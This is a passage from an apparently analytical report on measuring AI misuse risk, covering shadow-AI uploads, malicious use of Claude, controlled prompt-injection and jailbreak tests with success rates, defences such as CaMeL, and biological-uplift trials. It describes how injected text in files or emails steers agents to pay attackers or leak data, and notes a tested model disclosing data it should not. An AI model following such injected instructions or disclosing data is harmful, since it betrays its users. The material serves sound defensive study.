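A flagged upload is not necessarily a breach. The tool may have blocked it or mistaken a published code example for a company secret. If the upload went through, the AI provider received the text, but a competitor or criminal may never have seen it. In the Samsung case, engineers did disclose confidential code, but no misuse is known to have followed.

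Verizon counts a breach only when it can confirm that data reached an unauthorised party. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches from 145 countries. Flagged uploads are better understood as a measure of exposure and don't belong in that total. They show how much material would be at risk if a provider had a leak or an employee's personal account was compromised.

The logs are also incomplete. They don't record an employee photographing a screen with a private phone, or retyping a paragraph in words that no rule matches. Companies that have never bought such tools contribute no records, and they may be the more careless ones. The logs also don't measure how much useful work the employees got done, which matters to any employer deciding whether to ban the services or pay for approved accounts. Munera favours offering staff an equally convenient approved service, which seems sensible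 because nearly a third of them already use an unapproved one.

### The banned accounts

Verizon's study with Anthropic covered 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious use of Claude. The researchers matched each user's requests to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques, such as hiding a program's code or removing traces of a break-in. The median user had asked for help with about 15 techniques, and the most extreme users with 40 or 50. A novice who wants one malicious program might need only a few, so a median of 15 suggests that many users were getting help through much of an attack.

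Most of that help concerned familiar methods. The researchers measured how rare each technique was by counting the known malicious programs that used it. The median technique had 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect is "currently operational", meaning that attackers work faster and on a larger scale with methods that defenders already know how to detect.

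That is partly reassuring for companies, because their existing defences still apply. But faster attacks are still a problem, and many companies are already slow to fix flaws. Munera reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the software flaws on a US government list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. An attacker who can prepare an attack in hours has more time to use each flaw before it is fixed, even if the attack contains nothing new.

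Fewer than 1% of the 793 users, at most seven people, received a risk rating of high or critical. This is some evidence that very dangerous users were rare among those Anthropic caught. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, because Anthropic may have caught the less skilled ones more often. A skilled attacker may divide a task into innocent-looking pieces or use an open model that nobody monitors. A small number of serious users can also cause most of the damage, so the low percentage is a poor measure of the total harm.

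The data are also old for this field, because they end in February 2026, before considerably stronger models appeared. Anthropic's later report, which runs to August, describes attackers who found or exploited previously unknown flaws, something rare among the 793. Verizon itself cites VoidLink as an earlier warning sign. Researchers discovered this set of malicious programs in December 2025, and an AI agent had written it in six days.

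### Looking for rare events

The 793 accounts provide even less evidence about catastrophic misuse. The study used ATT&CK, a catalogue of computer attacks, so it was not designed to measure progress towards a biological weapon. Even if it had been, and the 793 were a random sample of malicious users, the sample might not have included anyone planning a mass attack. By the formula for planted keys, the chance of including at least one such person is nearly 100% if one malicious user in 100 has such a plan, 55% if one in 1,000 does, and 8% if one in 10,000 does. Shadow AI is so common by comparison that a random group of 20 employees would almost certainly include someone with a personal account.

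A provider can monitor all its users instead of a sample, but it then has to find a few dangerous people among a vast number of harmless ones. If a chatbot had 100 million users and ten were planning a biological attack, a filter that recognised 99% of plotters and wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000 would probably catch all ten. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless users, so reviewers would find about one plotter per 10,000 flagged accounts. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem with the hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons.

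Reviewers can do better if they can read a user's earlier conversations, because a plan may become clear only over several weeks. That requires the provider to store them, which zero data retention is meant to prevent. If the company's explanation is true, the MiniMax case involved a similar conflict, because a system meant to improve security stored the data of customers who had asked for none to be kept. A provider can still check prompts as they arrive without storing them. But Anthropic found the 35 or so research efforts linked to adversarial state institutions by searching 30 days of past activity, which it could do only because it had stored the conversations.

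## Controlled tests of prompt injection

Case reports and monitoring show little about how easily hostile text can take over an agent, because a hijacked agent often looks like one doing its job. Researchers can measure this by attacking agents in controlled tests. The best models of 2026 resist most single attempts, but an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds fairly often against some kinds of agent. How much a hijacked agent can do therefore matters too.

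### How a test works

Greshake and colleagues were the first to demonstrate indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They took control of several applications, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They showed that the attack was possible but did not establish how often it would work.

Later researchers built standard tests of prompt injection. AgentDojo, a widely used one from 2024, pairs a task from a user with a task from an attacker. For example, a user asks an agent with access to files and a bank account to pay the bill in a file. The researchers put hostile text in that file, meant to make the agent send money to the attacker. The agent's tools are simulated, so no real money moves. Software then checks the simulated account to see whether the attacker was paid.

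The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends a good deal on what counts as success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which human attackers scored only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The study's automated attackers had to achieve only the attacker's task. The stricter rule is closer to what a careful criminal wants, since a user whose task was not completed may investigate.

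### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because an attacker can send more emails if the first one fails. If the attempts are independent, the formula used earlier for planted keys gives the chance that at least one succeeds. At 1% per attempt, the chance for 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
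|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

Real prompt injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan, which used what it considered very strong attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

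The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of the test scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time per attempt in the rest. The average chance of success would then be 4.7% for a single attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. The actual scenarios surely vary more than that. But if this is roughly right, a company whose agent falls into the vulnerable group faces a higher risk than the average, while repeated attempts add little risk for a company whose agent is in the resistant group.

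Repeated attempts also matter for catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants forbidden help with a pathogen can rephrase the request many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore scores resistance to jailbreaks over a whole series of attempts, and a model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time. However, a weapon-maker would need useful answers to many questions, while one successful injection may be enough to steal a file.

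### Public competitions

In the largest competition, held in 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time when they aimed to make the agent reveal confidential information and 36.8% of the time when they aimed to make it take a forbidden action.

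These averages are much higher than 3.4%, the result of dividing 62,000 by 1.8 million, so the organisers must have grouped or weighted the attempts somehow.

The organisers also replayed selected successful attacks. For most models, the success rate approached 100% within ten tries. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. A criminal who can copy somebody else's attack therefore doesn't need the skill of the best contestants.

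*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later competition, run by Gray Swan, that tested only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering programming, tool use and computer use. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

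Some models probably became far more resistant between the two contests, but the results are hard to compare because the second contest had a stricter rule. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The scenarios and the set of models were also different.

The choice of model matters, though. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a family of Chinese models with downloadable weights, but on none of the closed models they tested.

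### Rates in system cards

Developers now publish their own success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The rates are hard to compare because developers test different kinds of agent, allow attackers different numbers of attempts, and do not always turn on safeguards, the filters and other checks around the model.

| Model | What the agent did | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
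|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operated a screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operated a screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Used a web browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Programmed, used tools or operated a computer | 15 | – | 8.5% |

A model's vulnerability to prompt injection can depend more on where it is used than on which model it is. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.6, which attackers could often hijack when it operated a screen, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, even without safeguards. A buyer who saw only the programming result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a desktop.

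Safeguards made the largest difference for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the hijacking rate without them fell from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, so training also helped. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

In July 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5, whose browser agent resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the model did less well on Gray Swan's more general test, where attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was higher, at 8.5%, on a Gray Swan benchmark that also allowed 15 attempts, but Gray Swan updates its attacks and may not have used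 the same ones on both models.

Tests also vary in the strength of the attacker. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an older model, GPT-5.1, in a copy of a public competition. OpenAI says GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that resists human volunteers may therefore still be vulnerable to a good automated attacker. Criminals don't have GPT-Red, but they may well get a similar tool.

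OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train and test its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's internal test. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's collection of 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests differ in other ways, but the smaller improvement on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that training against one attacker only partly protects a model against others.

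Direct attacks have become a much smaller problem. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of cases. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, which is a problem for companies because agents are useful largely for reading emails, web pages and documents that outsiders have written.

Anthropic's programming tests have also become harder. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the card for Claude Fable 5, which describes a test where the attacker adapted to the model's responses and had 200 attempts per scenario. The attacker's success rate was 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 thus scored worse than the older Opus 4.6 had in its programming test, more likely because the attacker was stronger than because the model was weaker.

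In outside tests, Google's models seem to have become more resistant to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the 2026 competition, and The Decoder reported attack success rates of up to 92% in Gray Swan's test for rivals of Opus 4.5 such as Gemini 3 Pro. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known test with any successful attacks on the later Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and benefits from finding them, but its claim also implies that attacks on that model failed in all other known tests.

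### Training and filters

Two kinds of defence lower the success rate of attacks. Developers can train a model on attacks until it learns to ignore them, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. They can also filter the model's input for hostile text or its output for suspicious actions. Both appeal to companies that have bought an agent because they leave most of its abilities intact.

Natanzi and Tang point out that a filter that looks for particular words is fragile, because an attacker can change the format, characters or language of a text without changing its meaning. They recommend combining filters that look for meaning with a more resistant model and controls on the model's actions.

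*The Attacker Moves Second* tested published defences against attackers who knew about them. The attackers got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Those inventors had mainly tested their defences against a fixed set of old attacks. A rate near zero is convincing only if the tester tried hard to beat that particular defence, and many of the rates companies advertise don't meet that standard.

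Attackers are also moving away from easily recognised text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a swindler persuades someone with a plausible story. A filter then has to judge whether an email is honest, which is hard even for an experienced employee.

### Limits on what an agent may do

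Other designs limit the harm when hostile text does fool the model. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known one, CaMeL, which uses two models and ordinary software that enforces rules.

In the earlier example of emailing a reminder to each supplier whose contract expires this quarter, the first model receives only the request, not the contracts. It writes a short program that searches the contracts, gets each supplier's address and expiry date, and sends the emails. The second model reads the contracts and picks out the addresses and dates, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before sending anything, the software checks a rule, such as one that allows contract details to go only to addresses on the company's list of suppliers.

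A hostile line in a contract can still make the second model return a false date or address, but it can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the line. If the address isn't on the list of allowed addresses, the software refuses to send the email. These limits don't depend on how persuasive the text is, so repeated attempts at the same forbidden action won't help the attacker.

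CaMeL completed 77% of the user tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and a typical task used nearly three times as many tokens. Companies that use CaMeL also need someone to write the rules, and users have to approve exceptions. If users get too many requests, they may start approving them without reading.

The loss in performance is much larger for agents that operate a screen, which are also the agents that most need protection. They normally look at each new page before deciding what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) instead has the planning model prepare for the possible pages before it sees any of them. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents. An attacker could still change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into a part of the plan that was legitimate but wrong for the situation.

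CaMeL also does little against text that merely misleads. If an employee asks for a summary of a hostile email, the summary may be false even though the agent has broken no rule. A company might accept that risk when summarizing a newsletter but not a contract.

An easier option is to tell the model when it must ask the user for approval. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces where the risk of harm came from ambiguous requests and confusing permissions rather than injected text. The policy cut the share of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.3% of the relevant tests without the policy and 4.5% with it. Such instructions depend on the model recognizing when they apply, whereas the software in CaMeL checks every time.

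Many companies could use a simpler version of the same idea by blocking an agent that reads outside email from sending anything without a person's approval. This prevents some useful automation, but it doesn't require two models and a new programming system. Training and filters would still be worth using because they reduce the number of attacks that these limits have to stop.

### Can the problem be solved?

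In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". David C argued in a December 2025 article that it may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. He advised companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI, which sells agents, calls resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem". The Decoder reports that the company conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

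The results for Opus 5 are the best evidence against this pessimism, but they don't refute it. Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Attackers also succeeded, though rarely, in Gray Swan's broader test.

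Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. The proof by Pant and colleagues described earlier rules out a guarantee for models that process instructions and data together, however well they are trained, but it leaves open an attack success rate low enough for most companies to accept, at least in a narrow setting such as browsing. For an agent that can move large sums of money, a guarantee is worth considerable inconvenience, and at present only limits outside the model can provide one.

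### From rates to losses

A company's risk from prompt injection depends on how often it is attacked as well as on the attack success rate. Laboratory tests don't measure how often attacks occur, because the testers choose how many to send. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside emails a day and follows the instructions in 0.5% of hostile ones. If one email in 100,000 is hostile, attackers will succeed about once in 55 years. If one in 1,000 is hostile, they will succeed nearly twice a year. Nobody has a good estimate of the share of emails that are hostile, so even a careful laboratory test leaves the expected number of incidents uncertain by a factor of 100 or more.

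Criminals also often get less feedback than contestants, who usually learn at once whether an attempt has worked. A criminal who emails a company may hear nothing, and repeated failures may alert its security staff. But a criminal can often rent the same model, practise in private and send only the version that works. The number of suspicious emails the company receives is then a poor guide to how many attempts the criminal has made.

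Many companies use the same few models, so an attack that works on one company's assistant may also work on thousands of others the same day, and may keep working until the developer changes the model or its filters.

The tests show even less about what an attacker would gain. A benchmark counts stealing an imitation customer list and adding a pointless calendar entry as one success each. The attackers on Wiz's decoy servers mostly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which costs a victim far less than losing its customer records. A single successful attack on an agent with access to the payroll could be very expensive, while an attacker may gain almost nothing from an agent that can reach only a public product catalogue, even by hijacking it every time.

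## Controlled trials of biological uplift

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they measure uplift with harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. This is less direct than testing prompt injection, which they can do by attacking a copy of an agent. In the largest laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage. But the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable advantage, and a later analysis suggests that bad advice from the models hindered many participants. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with the stronger models of 2026.

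### How an uplift trial works

Watching novices work with a model shows how well they do, but not how well they would have done with a search engine. Comparing people who chose to use a model with people who didn't doesn't solve this, because one group may be keener or more able. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally able and patient, so a big difference in results probably comes from the models.

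The person who judges the results should not know which group produced them. Otherwise, a judge who expects models to help might score borderline results from the model group too generously.

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each compared people with and without access to language models, but they judged written plans rather than laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff with no laboratory experience did the physical work. The pilot had no more than ten participants, so it was mainly useful as preparation for a larger trial.

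### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together the tasks imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing the three middle tasks, the "core sequence".

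All participants had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. A firewall blocked AI tools for the internet group. Participants had to work out the procedures themselves and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

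Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and shuffled the two groups' samples together, so the staff who tested them could not tell which participants had used a model. The participants themselves knew whether they had used one. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures.

| Measure | With models | Internet alone | P value |
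|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. For cell culture, the figure is 5.9%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The result for regular attenders falls below that threshold, but it is weaker evidence because the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random selection.

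### Why so few completions settle so little

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, four in the model group and five in the group without models. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

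Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, and a trial of this size would very probably have detected such a gap. Far fewer participants succeeded, and at those rates the trial had little chance of detecting a smaller gap. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would detect the effect only 36% of the time. It would miss even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

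The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that language models help at least a little. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers made it after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that results on one task are evidence about the others.

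The model group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed every step except the last one in molecular cloning. People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and the trial is reasonable evidence against a very large one, at least for those models and users.

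Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them, while participants who had models became less convinced that the models helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

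### A much larger effect on computer tasks

Another study, which appeared in the same month as Active Site's results, found a large benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific training alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one programming task each, with or without models.

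Accuracy rose from about 5% among novices without models to over 17% among novices with them, a little more than threefold. The researchers described the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for expert virologists. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

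The two studies probably reached different results because they measured success differently. Both used models from mid-2025, so better models can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers on a screen, while Active Site counted finished samples, which take a series of correct decisions followed by competent work. Novices with models still got about five out of six of Zhang's problems wrong, and one wrong decision in a laboratory can ruin the project.

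Suppose a project depends on three independent decisions, each as hard as a typical problem in the computer study, and allows only one attempt. The chance of getting all three right would be about 0.01% without models and 0.5% with them. Models would make success roughly 40 times as likely, yet a trial with 77 people in each group would probably record no successes. Active Site's tasks were clearly easier than that, since five people completed the core sequence with the internet alone, but the example shows that models can greatly improve people's answers while very few people finish the project.

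The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to find good instructions, and one result from the computer study suggests that this matters. On a long virology task, novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models did not help because everyone had received the scientific paper describing the method. This result is less reliable than the others because the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Models may help most with finding and understanding the right source, which a patient person can often do without them.

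Neither study shows what a skilled user could get out of the models. On several of Zhang's tests, the models did better alone than when novices used them. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. However, the heaviest model users were no more successful at cell culture than the lightest.

### Wrong advice at the cloning stage

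In November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that challenges a common interpretation of the Active Site result, that poor manual skill is what stops novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the model group's conversations and notebooks to find where each person went wrong in molecular cloning. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting work at the bench. They could make both choices on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

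In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the model group had asked for the correct materials but only 12 of those succeeded, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for several wrong items, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

| Outcome of the last attempt at cloning | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
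| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made the right choices but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If the same share of all 60 people who asked for materials had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper figure.

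Cloning was part of the core sequence, so at most 12 people in the model group could have completed that sequence, however much the models helped with the other steps. The models' mistakes about cloning may therefore explain much of the trial's disappointing main result. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models often gave wrong answers about cloning.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. A new trial could well find more uplift, but this is still a prediction. Of the 29 people who made the right choices, 17 failed anyway, and better advice about materials would not have helped them.

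### The dispute over hands-on skill

Sceptics of AI-assisted biological weapons rely heavily on what biologists call *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. According to the Los Alamos study, for example, people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge. Active Site's participants preferred YouTube to any model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

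SecureBio's scientists think the sceptics put too much trust in this barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. A novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks alone. Learning to follow a long procedure without missing a step takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. The three also note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that around 7,500 students, including some still at school, enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition each year.

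Those students usually have teachers, a working laboratory and colleagues who notice their mistakes, so their success is weaker evidence of what a lone novice could do. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture in eight weeks without a teacher, although experts had expected this to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But so few people could micropipette accurately at first that on the second day the organisers lowered the standard for moving on to other tasks.

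Both sides could accept that basic skills take weeks to learn and expert judgement takes years, but they disagree about which an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If that is right, inexperience protects the public only from people too impatient to learn them. The sceptics' position is stronger if a real project would keep producing unfamiliar failures, because a novice would get stuck where experience matters most. No published experiment settles this, and it would be hard to design a safe one.

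A model that diagnoses failures well could weaken the barrier by standing in for some of the expert's judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, because earlier tests mostly used tidy images from scientific papers and may have missed the ambiguity of ordinary results. Machines could also replace some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. But an amateur would have to buy such a robot or get access to one, which is itself an obstacle.

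SecureBio's staff helped write the computer-based study, the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, so the three are not independent sources. They may still be right, and the participants' notebooks are solid evidence, but a repeat by researchers who doubt the danger would be more convincing.

### Results for 2026 models

Newer models do much better on biology tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology troubleshooting test. That is more than twice the experts' average of 22% and about twice the score of novices using mid-2025 models in Zhang's study.

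Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as over the first threshold as a precaution, but judges that it falls short of the second.

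The human trials behind these judgements are small, and the participants produce plans rather than samples. Anthropic asked five teams to develop catastrophic scenarios with the help of Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an expert in operations and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquisition and production. Experts found critical gaps in all five plans.

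The goal of a second exercise with Mythos 5 was to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included a specialist in plant disease. Anthropic inferred that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, but if all six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better.

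Seven of the nine participants in that later exercise said they could not have completed the task without the model. Such statements are weak evidence. The internet group in Active Site's trial also became increasingly sure that models would have made a difference, but the trial found no clear sign that models helped.

Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift in biology, the level at which it saves an expert meaningful time. They also found that it presented guesses as real figures and got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. The novices who used the wrong materials in 2025 had much the same problem, so stronger models have not removed it.

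Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from the November system card. In an exercise with viruses that infect bacteria, no team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 remains below the second threshold, but criticizes Anthropic for not saying what score would cross it. The criticism is fair, because without a number fixed in advance, a company can keep calling each improvement too small to matter.

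Most of these trials used models without their usual safeguards, so they measure what a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version has strong biology safeguards and that only approved organisations can apply for the other. The earlier record on safeguards is mixed. In Zhang's study, almost 90% of the novices given models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

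### From laboratory tasks to an attack

Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, legal supplies and no reason to hide. The researchers simplified some of the tasks, cloning in particular, and participants did not have to combine them into one continuous project. The trial involved no dangerous pathogen and no attempt to spread one. Someone who completed all five tasks would still be a long way from carrying out an attack.

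These omissions make the trial a poor guide to a novice's absolute chance of success. They matter less for the comparison between the two groups, but models might help more, or less, with the parts that the trial left out. Forecasters seem to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

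In other ways the trial may understate the danger. A real attacker could take years instead of eight weeks, work with others, and become much better at using models. They might also be a trained biologist, and no published trial seems to have measured how much models help experts in the laboratory. A senior author on the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

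Controlled trials are also slow. A developer can test a new model for prompt injection before releasing it, but the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, mainly to check whether the quicker computer tests still predict what people can do in a laboratory. On that schedule, a dangerous model might be in use for months before a trial revealed the danger. The author considers that tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

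## Surveys, cost estimates and expert forecasts

Most published figures for the cost of a data leak or the probability of a catastrophe come from asking people. IBM's average of about $5 million is a fair guide to the cost of a medium-sized breach, but it doesn't show how likely a company is to have one. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe range from 0.2% a year to more than 20% over five years. They differ partly because the researchers asked different people about different events.

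### What a breach costs

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, the highest in the 21 editions of its annual report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the study and analysed the results. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

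About 21% of these organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. The average cost depended on the type of incident.

| Type of AI incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers) | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfigurations affecting AI | $5.25 million |
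| Malicious models | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion (inputs designed to fool a model) | $4.72 million |
| Compromised applications, APIs or plug-ins connected to AI | $4.37 million |

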